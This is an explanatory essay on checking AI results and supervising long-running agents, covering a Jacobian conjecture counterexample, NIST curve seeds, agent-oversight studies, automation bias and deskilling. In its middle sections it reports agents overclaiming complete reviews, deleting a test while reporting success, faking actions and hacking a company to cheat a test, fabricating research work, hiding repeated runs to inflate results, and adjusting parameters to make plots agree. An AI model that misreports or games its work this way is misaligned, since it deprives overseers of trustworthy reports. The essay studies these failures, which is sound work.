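Some results hardly need a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. The conjecture stated that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, and so never sends two different points to the same place.

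In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a map of three variables that breaks this rule. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With t = 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

- t³z + y²t(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xt²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check by hand that two points give the same three results. For (0, 0, −1/4), the results are −1/4, 0 and 0. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), both t and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the first result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are again 0. The remaining step is to show that the determinant is constant, and it is −2 everywhere. Tao calls the whole verification extremely quick, and *Jacobian conjecture solution* does it with a few lines of Mathematica, a program for symbolic mathematics.

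Finding the map was much harder. Tao notes that some 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed. He also derives the map another way. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so it can be split into one linear factor and one quadratic in three ways. Tao builds a map that multiplies the two parts back together, so three inputs give the same cubic. After a change of variables, he arrives at essentially the same counterexample. This derivation checks the result and also shows why three points share one output, which the calculation alone does not.

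Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in Isabelle. They used AI to help write the proofs, but Isabelle checked the final versions. They also proved that the expressions in their determinant are the map's partial derivatives, which closes one possible gap between the formal statement and the intended one. Their theorem covers every dimension from three upward, but not two dimensions, where the conjecture remains open.

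A model's memory would have been a poor check on the counterexample. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, what mathematicians used to believe about the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. A reader who relied on that answer would have rejected a correct result that takes minutes to verify.

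### Reproducing the elliptic-curve seeds

Published data can also provide a second way to check a historical claim. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each curve came from a "seed", a string of 20 bytes that the National Security Agency had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, based on an agency employee's recollection, that the seeds came from a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Claude found instead that they came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on the computer's clock.

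Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, tested the claim by reimplementing the algorithm in the programming language Go. Valsorda (2026) reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the right starting times from 1997 and 1998 produce the published seeds exactly. For example, starting at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997 leads to the seed of P-256, one of the standard curves.

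Valsorda's program followed Anthropic's description, so it was not an independent discovery. But the seeds it had to match had been public for 26 years, and neither he nor Claude could alter them. A wrong method would almost certainly not have matched them. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, so even several thousand attempts from each starting time give only about 2³⁹ candidates, out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible 20-byte seeds.

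The algorithm also produces about as many valid seeds that NIST never published, and Valsorda found no good reason why the agency skipped them. He therefore calculated how many options NIST would have had if it had chosen both the starting time and which of the first 16 suitable curves to use. The total was about a billion, or barely 30 bits, which he considers too few to hide a backdoor.

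## How do experts supervise agents that work for long stretches?

An agent that works for an hour makes dozens of choices before anyone sees a result, such as which files to read, which method to use and what to do when a step fails. If each of 40 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, about a third of runs will contain at least one error. The person reviewing the finished work has far more to check than after a single answer, and often sees only the agent's own summary.

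Early errors lead to more rework than late ones because later steps build on them. Suppose an agent makes an error in a 40-step task, the error is equally likely at any step, and an engineer has to redo everything from that step onward. If she reviews the work only at the end, she will redo about 20 steps on average. If she reviews it after every ten steps, she will redo about five, but she has to interrupt her own work four times instead of once. Frequent reviews are worth it when they are quick and later steps depend heavily on earlier ones.

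### Approving each action or watching the run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how Claude Code users supervise long-running work. The study measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of all turns took less than about 45 seconds. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes over about three months, ending in early January 2026.

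Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 used it in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic thinks people move from approving every action to letting Claude run and stepping in when it goes wrong as they gain experience. People who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because nothing happens without their permission. If so, experienced users have stopped vetting harmless steps so they can focus on the important ones.

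The same figures could also come from growing complacency. People may turn on automatic approval because nothing has gone wrong lately, and they may interrupt more often for reasons unrelated to vigilance. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Their turns may also contain more work. If each turn contains twice as much work as a beginner's, an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns is interrupting slightly less often than a beginner for the same amount of work.

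People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. The study tracked experience only for accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and came out five months later, so they averaged at least about five sessions a day. They may have been more willing to automate from the start.

Users interrupt Claude for different reasons. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. The first group looks like supervision, but much of the second may be impatience.

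To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need to know which turns went wrong. Here are two imaginary users with the same interruption rate over 1,000 turns, 100 of which contain a serious error:

| | Attentive user | Complacent user |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty turns interrupted | 70 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Sound turns interrupted | 20 of 900 | 81 of 900 |
| All turns interrupted | 9% | 9% |

Researchers could plant errors, or use later evidence such as failed tests and reversed changes to identify faulty turns. They would then have to follow the same people over time on similar tasks. After people switch to automatic approval, the share of faulty turns they catch should stay the same or rise if their supervision is improving, and fall if they are getting complacent, even while the total number of interruptions rises.

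People also seem to supervise agents least on the most complex work. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own products, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since nobody can approve thousands of steps one at a time.

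### What scientists want to check and control

Scientists who use agents care about more than whether the answer is right. The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. Their concerns were about validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

Several of them said they checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle mistakes and about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favored hypothesis. Reading the cited papers exposes false claims about them, but not contrary studies that the agent left out. To find those, a researcher needs to know what the agent searched for and what it discarded.

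The scientists' concerns about safeguards apply even when the result is correct. An agent that opens confidential patient files without permission has breached confidentiality, even if its analysis is accurate. Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how agents do them, and that a person must still take responsibility for the findings. One early-career biologist chose to limit AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach.

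Seventeen interviews can show which concerns exist but not how common they are. Ai2, which recruited the participants through its earlier survey work, also builds AI tools for science. The interviews describe what scientists want, but few people who delegate a task to save time will read a full record of the agent's actions.

### What an agent's report leaves out

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done. The researchers asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files such as mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. Each set contained one to four planted defects and was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers also asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

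The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents still skipped at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

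More than half of the claims of a complete review would have been false even if every agent that covered all the files had said so. The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but they did warn the reader. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates would probably be lower on small jobs.

In everyday use, the worst cases are much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge real coding sessions and found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of those at Transluce, the AI research organization where Zhang works. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. These rates leave out milder cases, and many of the sessions may have involved simpler work than a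 full review.

A second useful method is to check the agent's log, which is produced by its actions rather than its description of them. If an agent reports that it reviewed 60 files, a supervisor can have a program list the files it opened. But logs can also be unreliable. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR investigated and found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A log is more trustworthy if the agent can't write to it.

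Research papers contain many more claims to compare with the record. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and scientists at US national laboratories set the conditions that the results had to meet. None of the follow-ups met all of them. Of the 135 follow-ups, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that a language model did the grading and that a paper had to pass every item of the integrity check. A paper could therefore fail over a single mismatched number, so the 114 may not all be fabrications.

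Agents can also mislead without writing anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for the models to know it. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's gave no improvement.

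Both agents reported better results than this, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 identical runs will on average be almost two points above the mean. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. According to Owen and Bye, neither write-up contained a direct falsehood, but a reader wouldn't have learned from them that the techniques did little, came from earlier work, or both. To detect the effect of luck, a supervisor would have had to count the runs, or repeat the final method several times and average the scores, rather than just check each number against its file.

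### When the report is honest but the research is poor

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem: the agents' research was weak, even though the study found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results. The study gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to the machines they ran on, and supplied code to reproduce every result. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

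The agents lacked judgment. They began with reasonable ideas but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then dropped them too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside reviewing tool gave more favorable reviews than the others, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

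Rerunning the code would have confirmed the numbers in these papers but not shown why the experts rejected them. The best time to step in was probably during the first day, when the agents were discarding their most ambitious ideas on little evidence. An expert who asked then what data a fair test would need might have saved most of the six days.

This is early evidence, based on two papers. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

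### How a physicist supervised Claude through a calculation

In *vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz gives a fuller account of supervising an agent. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he directed Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray, and the aim was to predict its distribution correctly at a point where the standard approximations break down.

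Schwartz chose a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step. He was allowed to give Claude only written instructions. He couldn't edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on work by the models GPT and Gemini.

The three models drafted a plan, which Claude divided into 102 tasks in seven stages. It wrote up each task in a separate file, so Schwartz could check its progress. When Claude said it was ready for the second stage, he pointed out that it had done only seven of the 14 tasks in the first. After a crash, he told it to do one task at a time and let him read each summary before it went on.

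By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right and the plots matched expectations. Then Schwartz read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors behind the mismatch. He had Claude fix these problems until it reported no more mistakes, and asked for a plot with uncertainty bands. The plot looked excellent, but Claude had judged one of the sources of uncertainty he had asked for too large and dropped it, then smoothed the curve.

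The most serious error was near the beginning, in the factorization formula on which the whole paper rested. The formula splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to confirm it. He then gave Claude a single instruction to derive the faulty part from first principles, and Claude corrected it and redid the calculations that depended on it.

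Other errors came to light in different ways:

| Error | Check that exposed it |
|---|---|
| Formulas in the draft differed from Claude's own notes | Comparing the draft with the task files one by one |
| A key relationship was stated without derivation, and was wrong | Deriving it again from scratch |
| Bugs in the equations and the code | Standard cross-checks in the field |
| Missing terms that Claude, GPT and Gemini all overlooked | Schwartz's own review |

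One standard cross-check is that the answer shouldn't depend on an arbitrary energy scale that the calculation introduces. Another is that the new formula should reproduce simpler, known results when expanded step by step. Claude could do each check in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to do. When he asked it to verify the expansion, it repeatedly produced documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper.

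The first draft took three days, and getting the results right took about a week. The paper came out on January 5, 2026, after more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI, so it saved him a lot of time even with close supervision. The final plot looks similar to the faked one, and nobody could have told which was correct from the plots alone.

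This is one expert's account of his own success, published on Anthropic's site, and the model he used is now several generations old. Nobody knows whether errors remain in the paper. Schwartz could have done the calculation himself, which isn't true of everyone who gives an agent a technical job.

### Why rare errors are harder to notice

Schwartz found so many errors that he knew he had to check everything. A supervisor who seldom finds one has a harder job, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of the images they search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport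 screeners and is hard to reduce.

One cause is that attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. But this can't be the whole explanation. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* points out that people who look for two kinds of target at once miss the rarer kind more often, though mind wandering should make them miss both.

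People may also demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review research on such shifts in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Demanding more evidence can be sensible, because the same warning sign is more often a false alarm when errors are rare. For example, an odd-looking value might appear in 80% of faulty outputs and 5% of correct ones. If 10% of all outputs are faulty, 64% of those with the odd value will be faulty, but if only 1% of all outputs are faulty, that share falls to 14%. A reviewer who has followed up many false alarms will be tempted to ignore the next one, but she should still check it if missing an error would do serious harm.

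These experiments involve pictures, not code or derivations, so they apply to agents only by analogy, but the situations have a lot in common. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for brief signals, from medical screening, in which the image stays until the viewer moves on. Watching an agent's commands scroll past is like a vigilance experiment, and reading its finished work is like medical screening. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is a long time to watch for a rare event.

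Approving every action may protect people less than it seems to. On Anthropic's public API, only about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. Someone who vets them all will approve more than a hundred reversible actions for each irreversible one, and may be approving out of habit by the time it comes up. It would make more sense to require approval only for irreversible actions.

As models improve, errors become rarer (p falls), but the low-prevalence effect suggests that people will also catch a smaller share of them (d falls). Suppose an engineer catches 80% of errors when one run in ten contains an error, and 50% when one in a hundred does. Out of 1,000 runs, the number of errors she misses falls from 20 to five, a fourfold drop, even though the model makes ten times fewer errors. If she also starts giving the agent jobs on which a missed error does four times as much harm,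 the total harm from missed errors stays the same.

Telling reviewers to concentrate harder may not solve this. *Individual differences* describes a set of experiments in which neither slowing people down nor having them search in pairs helped them find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also caused more false alarms. Unlike a reviewer who gets bored, a program that compares an agent's report with the files the agent opened works the same way on the thousandth run as on the first. But it can't tell whether the agent gave up on a good idea after five hours.

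## How much does domain competence help, and does using AI wear it away?

A person has to know the subject to notice that an agent has dropped a good idea too early. This working knowledge, called domain competence, is easily confused with programming skill or experience with AI tools. For example, a hydrologist might ask an agent for a program that predicts floods from rain gauges, and the program might predict a flood peak before the rain that causes it. She sees that this is impossible because she knows rivers. A good programmer who knows nothing about rivers could trace the error to two data files that use different time zones. Someone who has worked with agents for months might have prevented it by describing the files in the first prompt. A senior engineer often has all three kinds of competence, so a study that compares seniors with juniors can't show which one caused a difference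 in their results.

### Expertise and success in 400,000 Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) helps separate knowledge of the task from a background in programming. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and left most of the execution decisions, such as which files to change, to Claude. Under this division, knowing what to ask for should matter more than knowing how to code it.

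Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and rated the person's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. The rating applies only to the task in the transcript, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is rated a novice. An accountant who has never used Python is rated an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong.

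Anthropic used the same model to judge whether people achieved their goals. A "verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic then compared sessions that had the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and separated people in software jobs from everyone else.

| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
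|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the task seems to bring most of the benefit. Many sessions leave no hard evidence of success or failure, so the low rates of verified success don't mean that experts usually fail.

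"Trouble" means an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. The figures for troubled sessions are harder to interpret because experts and novices get into trouble on different work. Experts' troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as novices' on average, so the work was probably harder, which would make experts look worse. The figures may also make novices look worse, because a novice who gets stuck on a routine job may be unusually lost.

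Claude also did more per prompt for experts, taking about 12 actions and writing 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the work. Once Anthropic controlled for those differences, each step up the scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 40% and 60% over the four steps from novice to expert.

Occupation mattered less. Claude could infer it in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names and vocabulary. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because managers more often tell Claude when they have what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

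Anthropic concludes that coding agents are making a background in coding less relevant, but the small gap between occupations doesn't show that programming skill hardly matters. An accountant who opens Claude Code probably knows more about programming than most accountants, and may also attempt simpler programs than an engineer would.

### One transcript, two ratings

Anthropic writes that success in its data is "determined by how well a person understands the problem". The data can't establish this, because the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and the two ratings overlap. For example, asking Claude to run tests can make a person look more expert, and passing those tests is also evidence of success.

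Experts can have a higher rate of verified success than novices even if expertise doesn't improve the code. Suppose both groups get working code in 60% of sessions, but novices ask for tests in a quarter of those sessions and experts in half. If tests are the only hard evidence of success, verified success will be 15% for novices and 30% for experts, which is close to the gap Anthropic found.

Testing can't easily explain the whole result, since novices also reached partial success less often, and partial success requires no hard evidence. But Claude still judges partial success from the transcript. If Claude keeps correcting the user, the user looks like a novice and the session seems to be going badly. A failing session may even lower the expertise rating, for example if a frustrated user starts writing vaguer prompts.

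Experience with the tool could have a similar effect. Someone who has used Claude Code for months may have learned to give precise instructions and ask for tests, which could make them look like an expert on an unfamiliar subject. Anthropic doesn't list this experience among the differences it controlled for.

A better test would rate expertise before the work began and judge success by what happened to the code afterward. Anthropic couldn't see whether people used the code. It reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can agree on a rating that mixes expertise with success. Expertise probably still helps, as it did when Schwartz found the wrong formula at the start of Claude's physics paper, but how much it helps is uncertain.

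### What programming skill still adds

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students a quiz to measure their programming skill, then had them build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the student's files or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the chatbot had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, now an old model. Afterward, the students answered questions about their own code and tried to add features without the agent.

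Students who used the agent built the game faster and more accurately than those who used the chatbot. Scores depended on programming skill only among chatbot users, with more skilled students doing better. But in both groups, more skilled students understood their code better, and agent users understood theirs much less well than chatbot users did (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). Although agent users started with better code, they did little better than chatbot users when they had to extend it.

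These results fit Anthropic's finding that people outside software can finish programming tasks with an agent, but they also show that people can do so without understanding the code. The students had the rules of the game in writing, and 25 of the 27 agent users copied requirements into their prompts, so they needed little skill to get a working game. They needed more skill to understand what the agent had written, as does anyone who has to find an error in the code.

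Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt. The groups had only seven and six students, respectively, and the file-by-file group had also scored higher on the first quiz.

### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

Even people who know a subject well can follow a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. With each image, the radiologists saw a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The sizes of these image groups come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by RSNA, the society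 that published the study.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. They still gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

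Some of those ratings would probably have been wrong without any suggestion. If the very experienced group could rate 65% of the images correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, not 37. That group also had only five people. Following the suggestions wasn't necessarily bad judgement, because after ten correct ones the radiologists had no reason to expect that 30% of the rest would be wrong.

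When an AI is seldom wrong, experience makes little difference to overall accuracy. At the rates in the table, with 30% of suggestions wrong, the very experienced group would be right on about 71% of images and the inexperienced group on 62%. If only 2% were wrong and people reacted the same way, the figures would be 82% and 79%. The very experienced radiologists would still catch more than twice as many of the AI's errors, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might underestimate the value of experience.

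A later experiment with brain scans found that experience gave stronger protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans both with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 23% of the time, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without AI. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

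Experts may find it easier to reject a false alarm than to notice an omission, because a false alarm gives them something to examine. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment in which the AI missed some cancers. On these cases, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and readers also looked at the cancers less. An engineer reading a model's list of possible failure modes faces the same difficulty, since the list may draw her attention away from any it leaves out.

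These experiments used image-recognition tools or made-up suggestions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* applies a similar design to a language model. Breast-imaging residents saw the model's risk estimates and an interpretation that was sometimes wrong. An error counted as automation bias only when the resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, which helps separate it from the resident's own mistakes. But residents are in training, so the study can't show whether long experience protects people from a language model's errors.

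### What happens to checking when skill fades

Competence raises d, the chance that a check finds an error, so losing competence makes checks less worthwhile. The engineer's three-hour check of a design load was worth the time because it caught 80% of errors. If she caught fewer than 30%, the check would not be worth doing, even though the model made as many errors as before. She should then skip it, which would give her even less practice.

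Delegating the load calculation might no longer save her time either. Without a check, it would take her about 10.6 hours on average, including the expected damage from errors, while doing it herself used to take about nine. But she may also have become worse at it.

People may lack the skill because they lost it or because they never learned it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied the second case in a randomized trial with 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that saw their code and could write the full solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then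 took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The paper reports this as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill people need to find a model's mistakes. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. But everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

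Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing their own errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people who fixed them had already worked through concepts covered in the quiz. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

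| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
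| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who is curious about Trio will probably ask more questions and learn more with any tool. Typing out the model's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores.

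The trial lasted about an hour. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, and participants had no reason to expect to need Trio again. A developer who will use a library for a year has more reason to learn it and more time to catch up. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which would have gained more from the opposite result. They expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents leave people less to do. Balepur and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although they tested how well students understood their own code, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere.

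### Are working developers losing practice?

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers compared programming with and without AI. They said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less, read less documentation and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often. They may now fix bugs in ways that teach them less about the program, though the survey didn't measure learning.

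Many developers, including some of Anthropic's own staff, worry that using AI will erode their skills. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of the practitioners surveyed named skill degradation as a challenge. This figure reflects their opinions about the risk and doesn't measure actual skill loss.

Nineteen of the 20 people interviewed for the same study said they built their understanding before delegating unfamiliar work. Fifteen asked an AI for explanations, and six consulted documentation or other references. By contrast, one interviewee used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology and could verify the project's behavior but not its code.

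### Endoscopists before and after AI

Evidence that experts lose a skill they already have is scarce even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days.

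The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

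AI may still not have caused the decline, because the study had no comparison clinics that went without it. The clinics were also much busier in the later period, when they did 1,382 examinations with and without AI. Poland had suspended its screening program, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra workload may have caused the decline. Chance may also have contributed. Detection fell most, by about 12 percentage points, at the clinic with the highest initial rate (39.7%), and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway.

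On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less attentive and that the AI made up only part of the loss. But the data are also consistent with the later patients having fewer adenomas, or with the doctors being more rushed on all days. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, though these were too rare for a precise comparison.

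Three months is a short time to forget a skill practiced for decades, so if AI did cause the decline, the doctors more likely became less focused when they had no marker to rely on. That habit might disappear soon after they stop using AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

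| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed clearly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by then, which could hide a loss of skill. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen by about five percentage points.

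Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI on other days. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had no chance to become dependent on it.

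## What do experiments show about how accurately skilled people rely on AI?

The experienced endoscopists in Norway may have ignored their AI, while many radiologists in the mammography experiment followed theirs when it was wrong. Researchers can test whether people avoid both mistakes by comparing how well they do with AI to how well they and the AI each do alone. Someone who took the AI's answer whenever it was right, and kept their own whenever the AI was wrong, would do at least as well as the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

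### Does a person with AI beat the better of the two?

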